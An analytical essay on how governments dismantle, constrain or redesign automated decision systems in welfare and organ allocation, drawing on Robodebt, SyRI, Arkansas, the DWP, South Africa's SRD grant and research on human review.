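Ending a system usually did nothing for the people it had already harmed. Johnson and colleagues found that most system owners never reviewed past decisions. In Idaho, however, the settlement restored people's original care budgets. British exam boards also withdrew all the A-level grades an algorithm had assigned and used teachers' assessments instead.

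### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid benefits, ran for nearly four years from 2016. It treated a person's average income as their actual income in every fortnight. If someone earned $1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, their average over the 26 fortnights was $500. They therefore appeared to have earned $500 a fortnight while on benefits, and to owe some of the money back.

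*Australian Social Services Scandals* (Carney, 2026) reports that the department's own data showed fewer than one in ten of its clients had steady incomes. The scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. It was unlawful because it averaged incomes, people had to disprove the debts themselves, and officials applied the wrong standard of proof.

Legal challenges eventually ended the scheme, but Redden and colleagues note that it first survived years of government reviews, press coverage and campaigning. Carney, a lawyer, sat on the tribunal that reviewed benefit decisions and helped to rule the debts unlawful. He attributes part of the delay to the department, which avoided appealing when it lost at the tribunal's first level because hearings and decisions at the next level would have been public. Only one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal.

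The government had to repay or write off $1.751 billion, and a further settlement in 2025 cost $548.5 million. The government also changed the law so that departments can't hide such rulings, and gave the Ombudsman stronger powers to see agency records. When Carney gave his lecture in December 2025, it had neither proposed the general law on automated decisions that a royal commission had recommended nor set up a body to audit such decisions.

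The scheme needed little replacement because the law already required officials to work out income for each fortnight, though this was hard to do properly. From 2004 to 2020, the welfare agency often put earnings in the wrong fortnight because payslips didn't show which days people had worked. The government later set aside $286 million for reparations.

Carney worries that similar methods are returning in disability support. In September 2025 the agency that runs Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme chose a standard assessment tool to help set people's budgets, with trials due from mid-2026. It had also tested Microsoft's Copilot for drafting budgets for human planners to consider. Unlike Robodebt, which calculated what people owed, these tools help determine what support they get. They carry a similar risk, because a standard method applied quickly to many people can repeat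 the same mistake for all of them.

Robodebt only partly supports the argument about purpose. Recovering real overpayments was lawful, and software that counted income correctly would have avoided most of the false debts. But the designers also meant to make people deal with a website instead of a public servant, and correct calculations would not have changed that.

### SyRI

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, let Dutch public bodies combine their records on work, tax, housing and benefits to look for possible fraud. Each warning sign was worth points, with less likely signs worth more. If a person's total passed a cutoff, the ministry could, after a human check, issue a report marking them as worth investigating. The ministry did not have to tell them, and the signs and the model were secret.

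Five civil society and client organisations and two individuals sued the state in March 2018, and the trade union FNV joined them. In February 2020 The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the legislation behind SyRI, which had been in force for six years, violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

The judges held that fighting fraud was a legitimate and pressing aim, and rejected the argument that SyRI was unjustified because its projects had produced nothing. The legislation failed because outsiders could not check how the model worked or whether it was biased. This was a serious concern because the government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. Johnson and colleagues say SyRI falsely predicted fraud by thousands of people, but they seem to have confused it with a separate scandal over childcare benefits.

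In the Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2020), a letter to parliament, State Secretary Tamara van Ark accepted the ruling and decided not to appeal. The government lost little by giving up SyRI, because it had been used in only five projects since 2015, none was still running, and no new requests had come in for some time. Van Ark also admitted that the tool had not proved effective against fraud.

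But Van Ark cited the court's view that such technology was legitimate, announced plans for a new instrument with better privacy safeguards, and wrote that other risk-based enforcement had to continue. Opponents of repair fear this kind of response, which uses a judgment about missing safeguards to argue for building a successor.

Similar work continued without SyRI. For *The Algorithm Addiction*, Lighthouse Reports obtained plans for anti-fraud projects aimed at particular neighbourhoods. The benefits authorities had flagged addresses for these projects using the risk model involved in the childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly labelled thousands of parents as fraudsters. Lighthouse Reports (2024) later wrote that the government had announced a halt to all such neighbourhood projects.

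The wider practice of combining records has since gained a new legal basis in the Data Processing by Partnerships Act, in force since 1 March 2025. The Act lets four existing partnerships process data together to fight organised crime and money laundering (Government of the Netherlands, *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act*, 2024). FNV and one of the other claimants in the SyRI case opposed it. The law resembles SyRI, but its stated targets are different and, as Computable reported, people are told when organisations exchange their data.

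### The Arkansas home-care formula

Nurses in Arkansas used to set the hours of home care for disabled and elderly people on Medicaid using their own judgment. On 1 January 2016, the state replaced this with a formula called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs), which set the hours from an assessment of each person. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who led the campaign against the formula, writes in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that about 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the programme faced cuts. People with conditions such as cerebral palsy and quadriplegia lost 20 to 50% of their hours, and some were left lying in their own waste.

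The first court victory left the formula in place. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016), a federal judge found that the state's Department of Human Services had not given people adequate notice of the change. Seven people on the programme sued in state court in January 2017. In May 2018, nearly two and a half years after the department started using the formula, Judge Wendell Griffen barred it from using the formula for anyone in the state.

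Griffen's ruling was also about notice. According to the chronology published by the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the court found that the department had not properly described the new method to the public when it made the rule. Griffen barred the formula only until the department adopted the rule correctly.

The department first tried an emergency rule, arguing that it had no other way to assess people. Griffen suspended the rule and held the department in contempt of court, though the state's Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding in April 2019. The department also took public comments, held five hearings and then adopted a permanent rule. As the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported, Griffen lifted the ban on the formula on 8 October 2018, less than five months after it began. By then, thousands of applications and annual reassessments were waiting.

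De Liban had argued that the department could go back to nurses' judgment. But a federal Medicaid official told the state it could not let nurses use discretion in setting hours, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The federal government had approved the programme on the understanding that Arkansas would use an objective tool. In December 2018 a panel of state lawmakers approved a different method for setting hours, which the department began using the following month.

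De Liban counts this as a victory, and the formula ended after three years. But Arkansas also introduced a new assessment, run by the private contractor Optum, to decide who qualified for care. An official had promised lawmakers that anyone eligible would stay eligible. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that by spring 2019 Optum's nurses had assessed 3,047 people for home care, and 951 of them, or 31%, did not qualify. Among people previously found eligible, the share was 27%. Some of those who lost eligibility may have recovered, and officials reversed a few decisions after a second assessment, but the promise was not kept.

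The campaign was not the only reason for the switch. Officials said that Arkansas already used the new tool for other Medicaid patients, and that the company supplying the old assessment's software wanted to stop.

Another lawsuit followed in May 2019, when Ginger Elder sued because the department had cut her care while her appeal was pending. Two others joined the case. The state settled for $460,000, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023), and agreed to continue people's care automatically when they appeal on time. The lawsuit was about how the department handled later cuts, although Johnson and colleagues present the money as compensation for the original formula.

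### Harsh policies without the software

The objection that a harsh policy can outlive its software has some support in all three countries. Arkansas stopped using one formula and then turned many people away with a different assessment. Dutch inspection teams carried out 160 projects between 2008 and 2014, only 22 of which used SyRI or its precursors, and they kept visiting poor neighbourhoods after the ruling. *Hollow rights victories?*, an OpenGlobalRights essay on Dutch digital rights cases, attributes the childcare benefits scandal to the country's political climate, including its hostility to immigrants.

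The objection is awkward for people who want to dismantle a system because of its purpose, since deleting the software can't be enough to fix that. The welfare groups that want to abolish Australia's penalties avoid this by demanding an end to the policy as well as the software, but they then have to win a much larger political argument.

Supporters of dismantling can reply that software changes how much damage a harsh policy does. Before Robodebt, officials raised about 20,000 debts a year, and at its peak the scheme raised that many in a week. At the old rate, officials would have needed about 40 years to raise the scheme's 794,000 debts. Long before then, some of those affected would probably have won appeals and exposed the mistake. Removing the software restores the limit on how fast the agency can raise debts, provided that the agency doesn't replace it with something equally fast.

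Removing one system can also prompt officials to review others. Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory* reports that the Dutch employment agency started reviewing its fraud systems in response to the SyRI ruling, and that many municipal councils began to question local ones. The tax authority also shut down a fraud system, though the fund attributes that to investigations by the data protection authority. These effects were incomplete, as the neighbourhood projects showed.

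Banning a type of system in advance may work better than suing over one product at a time. Johnson and colleagues found that bans took far less time than applying existing laws in court. A ban also covers the next supplier. The National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State*, about a lawsuit against Nebraska's new disability assessments, shows why this matters. It links cuts in Arkansas and Washington DC to tools from interRAI, which developed the Arkansas formula. De Liban, who now leads the campaign group TechTonic Justice, is criticising Nebraska's system too.

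### Whether the known cases were the easy ones

The published cases may also make dismantling look easier than it is. Only half of the systems that Redden and colleagues counted had been in use, and in 16 of the 61 cases government agencies gave up facial recognition. A police force that stops using face searches can go back to its older methods the same day.

Supporters can answer that both studies also include systems in heavy use. Michigan stopped using software for automated fraud assessments in unemployment benefits, and Idaho's home-care formula set the budgets of people who needed daily help. The bias could also run the other way, because agencies that drop a system quietly may never appear in a study based on press reports. Few people outside the agency would have known about one small case without the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Prevention & enforcement*, which recorded in October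 2024 that developers had stopped work on a model for predicting whether benefit claimants registered as living alone really lived with someone.

These replies show that governments can remove systems in heavy use, but not that doing so is usually easy. Robodebt and SyRI were both additions to a benefits system that could pay people without them, so stopping them interrupted no payments. The Arkansas formula, however, helped to deliver the service. The court's ban on it was in force for less than five months, and lasting change came only when the state had another method ready.

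Carney ruled against Robodebt, but he thinks the government cannot simply turn off Australia's penalties system, because long contracts with private employment services are built around it. He expects changing it to take two years or more.

Recent removals have been narrower. Hill and Inman (2025) told Arkansas care providers that the state would stop using the Optum assessment to decide how much help people need under one Medicaid programme, State Plan Personal Care, and would use a functional assessment and treatment plan instead. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Personal Care and Arkansas Independent Assessment Provider Manuals* (2025) proposed making the change on 1 April 2026. In the Netherlands, a commission went further in May 2026, urging a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *Recipients of childcare benefits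 with dual nationality* (2026).

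## The case for constraining by law and human review

The argument for constraining a system is that a government can correct its faults while keeping the service it helps to deliver. Somebody has to decide who qualifies for a benefit, and officials who decide by hand make mistakes too. Australia's welfare agency had been assigning people's earnings to the wrong fortnight for years before Robodebt. If a court or legislature can identify the fault, such as counting a relative's gift as income, the agency can stop doing that and keep paying everyone else.

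Limiting an automated system also requires less political agreement than abolishing it. People who think fraud checks are too harsh and people who think they are too lenient can both accept that an official should read the file before refusing a claim.

The obvious weakness of legal limits is that an agency may fail to apply them. Australia's penalty software, for example, did not account for the discretion that Parliament had given officials in 2022. How well constraint works therefore depends largely on whether anyone is required to stop a system that breaks its limits, and on whether human reviewers change its results in practice.

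### Britain's fraud model for benefit advances

The DWP has kept using its Advances Model despite finding signs of bias. An advance is a repayable sum for people to live on until their first Universal Credit payment. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion, according to its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (DWP, 2025). It used to make every claimant attend an appointment before getting an advance. After it opened online applications, auditors suspected 100,000 fraudulent claims in about 18 months, worth £98 million to £147 million (Trendall, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, 2026).

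When the Department for Work and Pensions' model flags a Universal Credit advance as a fraud risk, an official decides whether to pay it. The department's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes two precautions against officials deferring to the model. Officials see no risk rating and don't know whether the model picked the case, and their queue also contains requests from a random control group.

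Officials reject flagged requests about three times as often as randomly selected ones. The department puts fraud and error at no more than £60 million of the £0.8 billion, or 7.5%. If officials rejected 7.5% of the random requests, they would reject 22.5% of the flagged ones and approve the rest. This estimate is rough because it treats a share of the money as a share of the requests, but it suggests that most people the model flags are entitled to their advance. Those whom officials approve wait a median of one extra day.

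The savings are small. The department's most senior official told MPs in a letter that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. Estimated fraud on advances has fallen sharply, but the official credited the department's wider controls with preventing much more of it than the model. Trendall asked whether the model had earned back its cost, and the department did not say. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* put spending on all of the department's advanced analytics at around £70 million over three years, with a target of saving £6.1 billion by 2030–31.

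An internal analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in an AI fraud detection system at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee then criticised the DWP for not doing enough to understand the effects of machine learning, and the DWP promised to publish its bias analysis, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

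The published assessment of July 2025 found that the model flagged foreign nationals more often than British nationals, although officials were no more likely to reject foreign nationals once flagged. It also flagged people over 44 more often than those aged 35 to 44, and those flags were correct less often. Age was the only legally protected characteristic the department could measure, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its equality questions. The department decided to keep the model and retrain it.

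In August 2026 the IMA, which monitors the rights of European citizens in Britain, closed its inquiry into the model. According to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), it was satisfied with the safeguards after the department showed it, in confidence, that nationality was not a risk factor. This is only partly reassuring, because the department's own figures suggest that a model can flag foreigners more often without using nationality as an input.

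The department also measures accuracy in a somewhat circular way. It counts a flag as correct if an official rejects the request, and it trains the model on past outcomes. If officials are too suspicious of some group, the model will look accurate for that group and learn to flag more of its members.

A simpler limit reduced the harm false alarms did to claimants without changing the detection software. The department stopped routinely suspending Universal Credit claims while officials investigated flags from the software, according to the news report *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*.

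People's dependence on the service is a weak reason to keep this particular model. The model selects which requests an official reads, so switching it off would not interrupt any advances. The department says the alternatives are to do nothing about fraud or to demand evidence from everyone, which would slow down honest claimants. But it also says it has several other fraud controls, and on the disclosed figures it would lose at most about £1.7 million a year in direct savings.

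### What the legal instruments require

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. A country can authorise such decisions by law if it provides suitable safeguards. Because the right covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, agencies are tempted to add an official and declare the rule satisfied. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score draws strongly on it.

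In 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned the employment service from using a model that scored job seekers' prospects. A court lifted the ban that December, accepting that counsellors made the final decisions. In 2023 a higher court sent the case back to have it examined more closely how much the scores influenced those decisions.

Britain loosened its version of the rule with a bill that Parliament passed in 2025. *Everything, everywhere, all at once*, a Computer Weekly opinion piece written while the bill was in Parliament, warned that it would allow solely automated decisions unless they used especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The act still lets people contest such a decision and ask for a human to intervene, so the piece overstated the danger when it warned that the bill would leave people without recourse.

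The EU's AI Act classifies software as high-risk if public bodies use it to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits. The developer must design it so that people can oversee and stop it. The agency must assign competent staff to do so, and must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. If the agency has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the developer and the regulator. The act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, so a scheme like Robodebt would probably fall outside it.

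Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making assigns each system to one of four levels, based on an impact assessment, and sets requirements for each level. At the top two levels, a human must make the final decision.

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for US federal agencies' "high-impact" AI, including systems that help decide who gets benefits. Agencies must test a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and offer people an appeal. They must stop using a system that does not meet these requirements. The memorandum does not bind state governments, so it would not have covered the Arkansas home-care formula.

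Australia is less far along. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that the federal government was moving to regulate such decisions, with the Attorney-General in charge. From 10 December 2026, a narrower amendment to privacy law will require organisations, including federal agencies, to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they automate.

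| Instrument | When it applies | What can follow a breach | Must the agency stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Since May 2018 | Regulators can ban the processing; each country decides whether public bodies can be fined | If a regulator or court orders it |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | From 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026; by August 2030 for systems public bodies already use | Regulators can order correction or withdrawal | Yes, if the agency has reason to see a danger to health, safety or rights |
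| Canada's directive | Since April 2020 | Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees departments, chooses the measures | Not automatically |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Minimum practices since April 2026 | The budget office can review compliance | Yes, unless the agency grants a waiver |
| Australia's privacy amendment | From 10 December 2026 | The privacy regulator can act | No |

The two explicit duties to stop are weakest for embedded systems. An American agency can waive a minimum practice if following it would create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations, and an agency could claim this for almost any system it can't work without. The European duty has no such waiver, but it depends on the agency recognising the danger. DEWR believed for well over a year that its unlawful cancellations were lawful, so it had no reason to suspend them.

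### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to working-age adults with almost no income. About 8 million people receive it (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). The government introduced it in May 2020 in response to the pandemic and has extended it repeatedly, most recently to March 2028.

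People can apply only online. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) compares each applicant with government databases and checks their bank account every month. If more than R624 came in, they don't qualify for that month, even if the money was a loan or was meant for someone else. When stricter rules took effect in April 2022, approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million in a month. The software can't account for all of that fall, because the same rules cut the income limit from R595 to R350. The government raised the limit to R624 later that year, after a legal challenge.

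The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the rules in court and won in January 2025. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Judge Twala (2025) noted that both sides accepted the databases were unreliable. He called it absurd to expect poor applicants to correct the government's own records. He held that the fully automated bank check was unfair and unreasonable because it ignored why money had arrived. He also concluded that the government kept the check in order to pay fewer people.

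Twala changed the regulations without ordering SASSA to shut the system down. He added words so that people could also apply at SASSA's offices, defined income as money received regularly, and struck out both the bank and the database checks. He also let people submit new evidence when they appealed, and gave the government four months to produce one plan for fixing late payments and another for raising the grant and the income limit. SASSA could still have assessed applicants using a signed declaration and a questionnaire.

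The claimants had also proposed a milder remedy in case the judge would not strike out the bank check, closer to constraining the check than removing it. SASSA would have had to ignore the results until it convinced the court that it had fixed specific faults, such as counting the same money twice within a household. The judge struck out the check instead. He also refused the government's request for about two years to comply, because the people affected did not know where their next meal would come from.

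None of this has taken effect. Under the *Superior Courts Act, 2013* (Acts Online, 2013), an appeal suspends a court's order unless the court finds exceptional circumstances. The social development department announced its appeal within weeks and said SASSA would keep paying under the existing guidelines, according to The Citizen's *Covid-19 SRD grants will still be paid this month*. Twala ruled on the department's application for leave to appeal in March 2025. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not given judgment three months later.

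The payments and the checks both continued. Anyone the software wrongly refused every month from February 2025 to November 2026 missed 22 payments, or R8,140 in total. The department has also put the grant's permanent replacement on hold until the appeal court rules. IEJ's *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* alleges that the Treasury has meanwhile pressed SASSA to extend the same kind of checks to grants for children, older people and disabled people.

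Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reported that the state's lawyer told the appeal that about 15 million people were on the system and that processing them by hand would cause "administrative paralysis". The worry about manual processing is reasonable. If an official needed five minutes per person each month and worked 150 hours, SASSA would need more than 8,000 officials for this grant alone. But the order required offices to accept applications, appeals to accept evidence, and SASSA to stop using two unreliable checks, and it did not require an official to process every case.

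The Treasury warned that fraud would rise once those checks fell away and that the grant would become unaffordable. It calculated that paying the present R370 to 16.8 million people would cost R70.6 billion a year, about double the R35.2 billion total in March 2025, according to BizCommunity's *SRD Grant Future In Spotlight As Treasury Challenges Court Order* (2026). If the Treasury is right, much of the dispute is about how many poor people the state should pay. Better software could remove wrongful refusals but would not provide the money to pay them.

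The government has asked for at least 12 months to respond if it loses. South African courts can grant this time because the constitution lets them suspend a finding of invalidity while the government corrects the fault. The Constitutional Court went further in an earlier case about SASSA. In 2014 it declared the agency's contract with Cash Paymaster Services, which paid out social grants, invalid, but left the contract running. When SASSA still had no replacement in March 2017, the court ordered the company to keep paying grants for another year and made the agency report on its progress. People got their grants, but the unlawful contract continued for years after the original ruling.

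A similar order could keep the monthly payments going while barring SASSA from refusing anyone solely because of a bank deposit. This seems better than full suspension or immediate removal of every check, since people wrongly refused would not have to suffer for the delay. Mark Gaffley takes a compatible view in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), writing that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful but need monitoring. He is not neutral, since he is a director of a research centre that joined the appeal to argue for safeguards, according to Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* (2026).

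### Ben Green's objection to human review

Most of these legal limits rely on an official who can overrule the software. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that this reliance is misplaced. Green examined 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials kept their discretion, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. All depended on people being able to recognise and correct bad results, but Green found little support for this in the research.

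The policies can then make matters worse, because they let an agency defend a doubtful system by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and blame that official when something goes wrong. The DWP's defence of its Advances Model is somewhat like this, since it calls the human decision "the ultimate safeguard".

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that their proposed form of review works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to approve the plan. This would put the burden of proof on agencies, which at present usually have to show only that a reviewer exists.

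From 2014, Polish job centres used software that scored 24 items of information about each unemployed person and placed them in one of three groups. The group determined what help they could get, and people in the third were offered very little. Clerks could change the result, but official figures showed that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), written by Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reports that clerks lacked time and that some feared trouble with their supervisors if they disagreed with the computer.

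Clerks changed 0.58% of the software's results. If the software misplaced even 5% of people, they could have corrected at most about one mistake in nine, but the low rate of changes could also mean that the software was nearly always right. The government abandoned the profiling in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal found fault with its legal basis.

### When reviewers catch mistakes

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines how child-welfare staff in Allegheny County used a screening tool when deciding which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault had made the tool show some wrong scores, and the researchers could later calculate what those scores should have been. Staff changed their behaviour after the tool was introduced, but they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even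 where overruling it needed a supervisor's approval.

They didn't know about the fault, but they had heard what the caller alleged and could look up the family's records, so they could notice when a score did not fit. A Polish clerk, by contrast, had only a few minutes and a completed questionnaire. A later study, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022), found that the tool alone would have produced a 20-point gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went to investigation. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points.

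Experimental evidence on why reviewers defer is mixed. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. They tested for automation bias, which is following a computer's advice despite signs that it is wrong. Participants followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert, including in the third experiment, where the participants were civil servants.

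In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority, whether it came from a person or a computer. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, which had broken shortly before, had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, this alertness might fade as people forget the scandal. The scenarios were also hypothetical, with no queue of waiting cases and no supervisor.

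Newer work is mostly discouraging about human review as a cure for bias. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues for the European Commission's research centre, tested 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany on hiring and lending decisions. Participants followed a discriminatory system about as readily as a fair one. Their own preferences also affected the outcome, so a fair system did not guarantee a fair decision.

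*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, offers stronger evidence, drawn from real decisions. In about 1,900 criminal cases in Wisconsin, researchers randomized whether the judge saw a computer-generated risk assessment before deciding on bail. Seeing it did not make the judges' decisions more accurate, but following it mechanically would have produced worse decisions than the judges made. Keeping a human decision-maker was therefore worthwhile in that court, though it is less clear that using the software was.

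That result is consistent with *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people alone outperformed the AI, and to worsen results when the AI alone outperformed people. A reviewer who is less accurate than the system will often replace its good answers with bad ones.

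### Conditions for useful review

The successes and failures differ most clearly in what the reviewer knows. The Allegheny staff had information that the tool lacked. In South Africa, the rules barred people from submitting anything on appeal that they had not provided when they applied. An appeal body that can look only at the original data has little chance of discovering that the data were wrong. The claimants told the appeal court that 99% of appeals failed and that a third of database results wrongly excluded someone (Roberts 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). These are one side's figures, but the government conceded before the High Court that the process was too narrow.

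Reviewers also need enough time, and must be able to disagree with the system without getting into trouble. Poland gave its clerks the formal power to change a profile, but neither the time nor the protection to use it. Allegheny staff overrode the system even though they needed a supervisor's approval, so a modest obstacle may be tolerable if the reviewer has good grounds for disagreeing.

It helps if reviewers form their own view before they see the system's output. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos gave 199 people a decision task with an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Making participants decide first, or wait for the advice, reduced their tendency to accept its mistakes more than showing them explanations did. Participants liked these designs least, and an agency with a long queue may be tempted to drop them. The DWP goes further by hiding both the score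 and the reason for the referral. That can't work for every system, because an official who has to approve a home-care budget, for example, needs to see the proposed number of hours.

Even good reviewers can only correct the cases they see. The DWP's officials appear to overrule the model often, yet foreign nationals still go through more checks than British ones, because the extra scrutiny has already happened by the time an official opens the file. People whom a system wrongly passes over may never reach a reviewer. Review also can't fix a bad threshold or formula unless someone counts the corrections and uses them to change the system.

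An agency can test whether its reviewers are effective. It can mix random cases into their queue, as the DWP does, and have a second official decide some of the same files without knowing the first result. It can also insert files with known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. The agency can't judge reviewers by their approval rate alone, because one who approves 99% of results might be careless or might be checking an excellent system.

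## The case for renegotiating what the system aims at

Human reviewers and legal limits act on a system's results but usually do not change its objective. In the example of the 100 hours of care, the guaranteed minimum left the lowest-scored client with only 20 hours. Similarly, a fraud model that picks out only people who may have received too much will not find people who received too little, however carefully reviewers check its results.

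Supporters of renegotiation want governments to change the system's objective with the help of the people subject to it. Officials tend to choose quantities they can easily measure, such as cost or detected fraud. These can miss harms that claimants know about, such as being unable to pay the rent because of a two-week delay. Some choices also depend on values. Surgeons don't learn from medical training how much a child's chance of a transplant should count against an older patient's, so there is little reason to leave that choice to surgeons or programmers alone.

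An agency can change a system's objective, the supplier's contract or the public's say without changing the other two. For example, it might win the right to read the source code but keep a harmful formula, or invite the public to comment on a formula that only the supplier can edit. The United States has been changing all three in its organ allocation system while the system continues to match donated organs with patients.

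### How American patients get a place in the queue for lungs

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the national rules for allocating donated organs. Its members include transplant hospitals and the organisations that recover organs from donors. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a federal agency, oversees it. Until 2023, the lung rules sorted patients into classes with hard boundaries, such as inside or outside a circle around the donor's hospital. Within each class, a score ranked patients by how urgently they needed a transplant and how long they were likely to survive after one, with urgency counting twice as much as survival.

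On 9 March 2023 the OPTN replaced the classes with a single score of up to 100 points, an approach it calls continuous distribution. For each factor, the software converts the patient's data to a number from 0 to 1 and multiplies it by the factor's weight, then adds up the results. Urgency depends on the patient's expected survival over the next year without a transplant, and benefit on expected survival over five years with one. For fairness, the score adds points for people who are hard to match because of blood type, antibodies or height, for children, and for people who once donated an organ. Patients also get points for being closer to the donor's hospital, which the OPTN calls placement efficiency. Although the formula ranks patients rather than optimising an outcome, setting its weights involves the same kind of choice as setting an objective.

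The OPTN asked the public about those weights in 2020. Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, reports that 196 people took part, spending an average of eight minutes. They compared two factors at a time, saying which mattered more and by how much on a scale from 1 to 9. Software converted their answers into percentages. The network's lung committee used the results alongside its own answers, chose some sets of weights for statisticians to simulate, and then drafted a policy.

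| Factor | Public exercise, 2020 | Score at launch, 2023 | Score since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 18% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival after transplant | 19% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Hard to match | 18% | 15% | 14.2% |
| Under 18 | 22% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Past living donor | 11% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Placement efficiency | 10% | 10% | 15% |

The public's answers seem to have had some influence. A meeting summary from OPTN (2020) shows that the committee at first wanted urgency to count three times as much as survival, while every group of participants wanted something closer to equal weights. The final score weighted the two equally. The simulations may also have contributed to that change. One person at the meeting suspected that participants had been thinking of long-term survival, although the question was about a single year.

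The exercise also showed how strongly the old rules had favoured nearby patients. A research firm estimated that proximity carried 81% of the weight. That figure is inflated because it comes from comparing a patient at the donor's own hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, but Alcorn notes that proximity still outweighed every other factor at more realistic distances.

Few of the participants were waiting for lungs, and 44% were hospital professionals. OPTN counted 17% of the 57 patients, about ten people, as transplant candidates or their relatives. Many of the patients lived around Washington DC because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part. Staff replied that informed answers mattered more than a large sample. That is reasonable for a technical exercise, but it makes the results weak evidence of public consent.

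Participants may also have been asked the wrong question. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should say what results they want, such as fewer deaths on the waiting list, and leave a computer to find a policy that produces them. Someone who wants fewer deaths has no obvious way to know whether urgency should get a weight of 18% or 25%. The researchers asked each participant about 40 questions comparing overall results for heart patients. Judged by the combined answers, the current American heart policy achieved 66% of the best score possible with hindsight, and a policy designed around the answers achieved 95%. The new policy was bound to do well on a measure it was designed to maximise, so the current policy's shortfall is the more interesting result.

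### Results for patients, and the dispute over distance

A year after the change, the rate of lung transplants had risen from 281 to 327 for every 100 years patients spent waiting, according to HRSA's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent One Year After Continuous Distribution*. Removals from the list because a patient died or became too sick fell by 29%, from 24 to 17. These are before-and-after comparisons, and deaths on the list had already been falling for a decade, so the new score may not explain all of the improvement. Shin, Tunc and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*, report that a two-year review found short-term survival after transplants about the same as before.

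The first version of the score put patients with blood type O at a disadvantage. The OPTN revised the blood-type scale on 27 September 2023, less than seven months after launch, without stopping the system. A later review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, found that access had improved for women, short patients and some people with antibodies that make matching difficult, but that type O patients and those with the most antibodies were still at a disadvantage.

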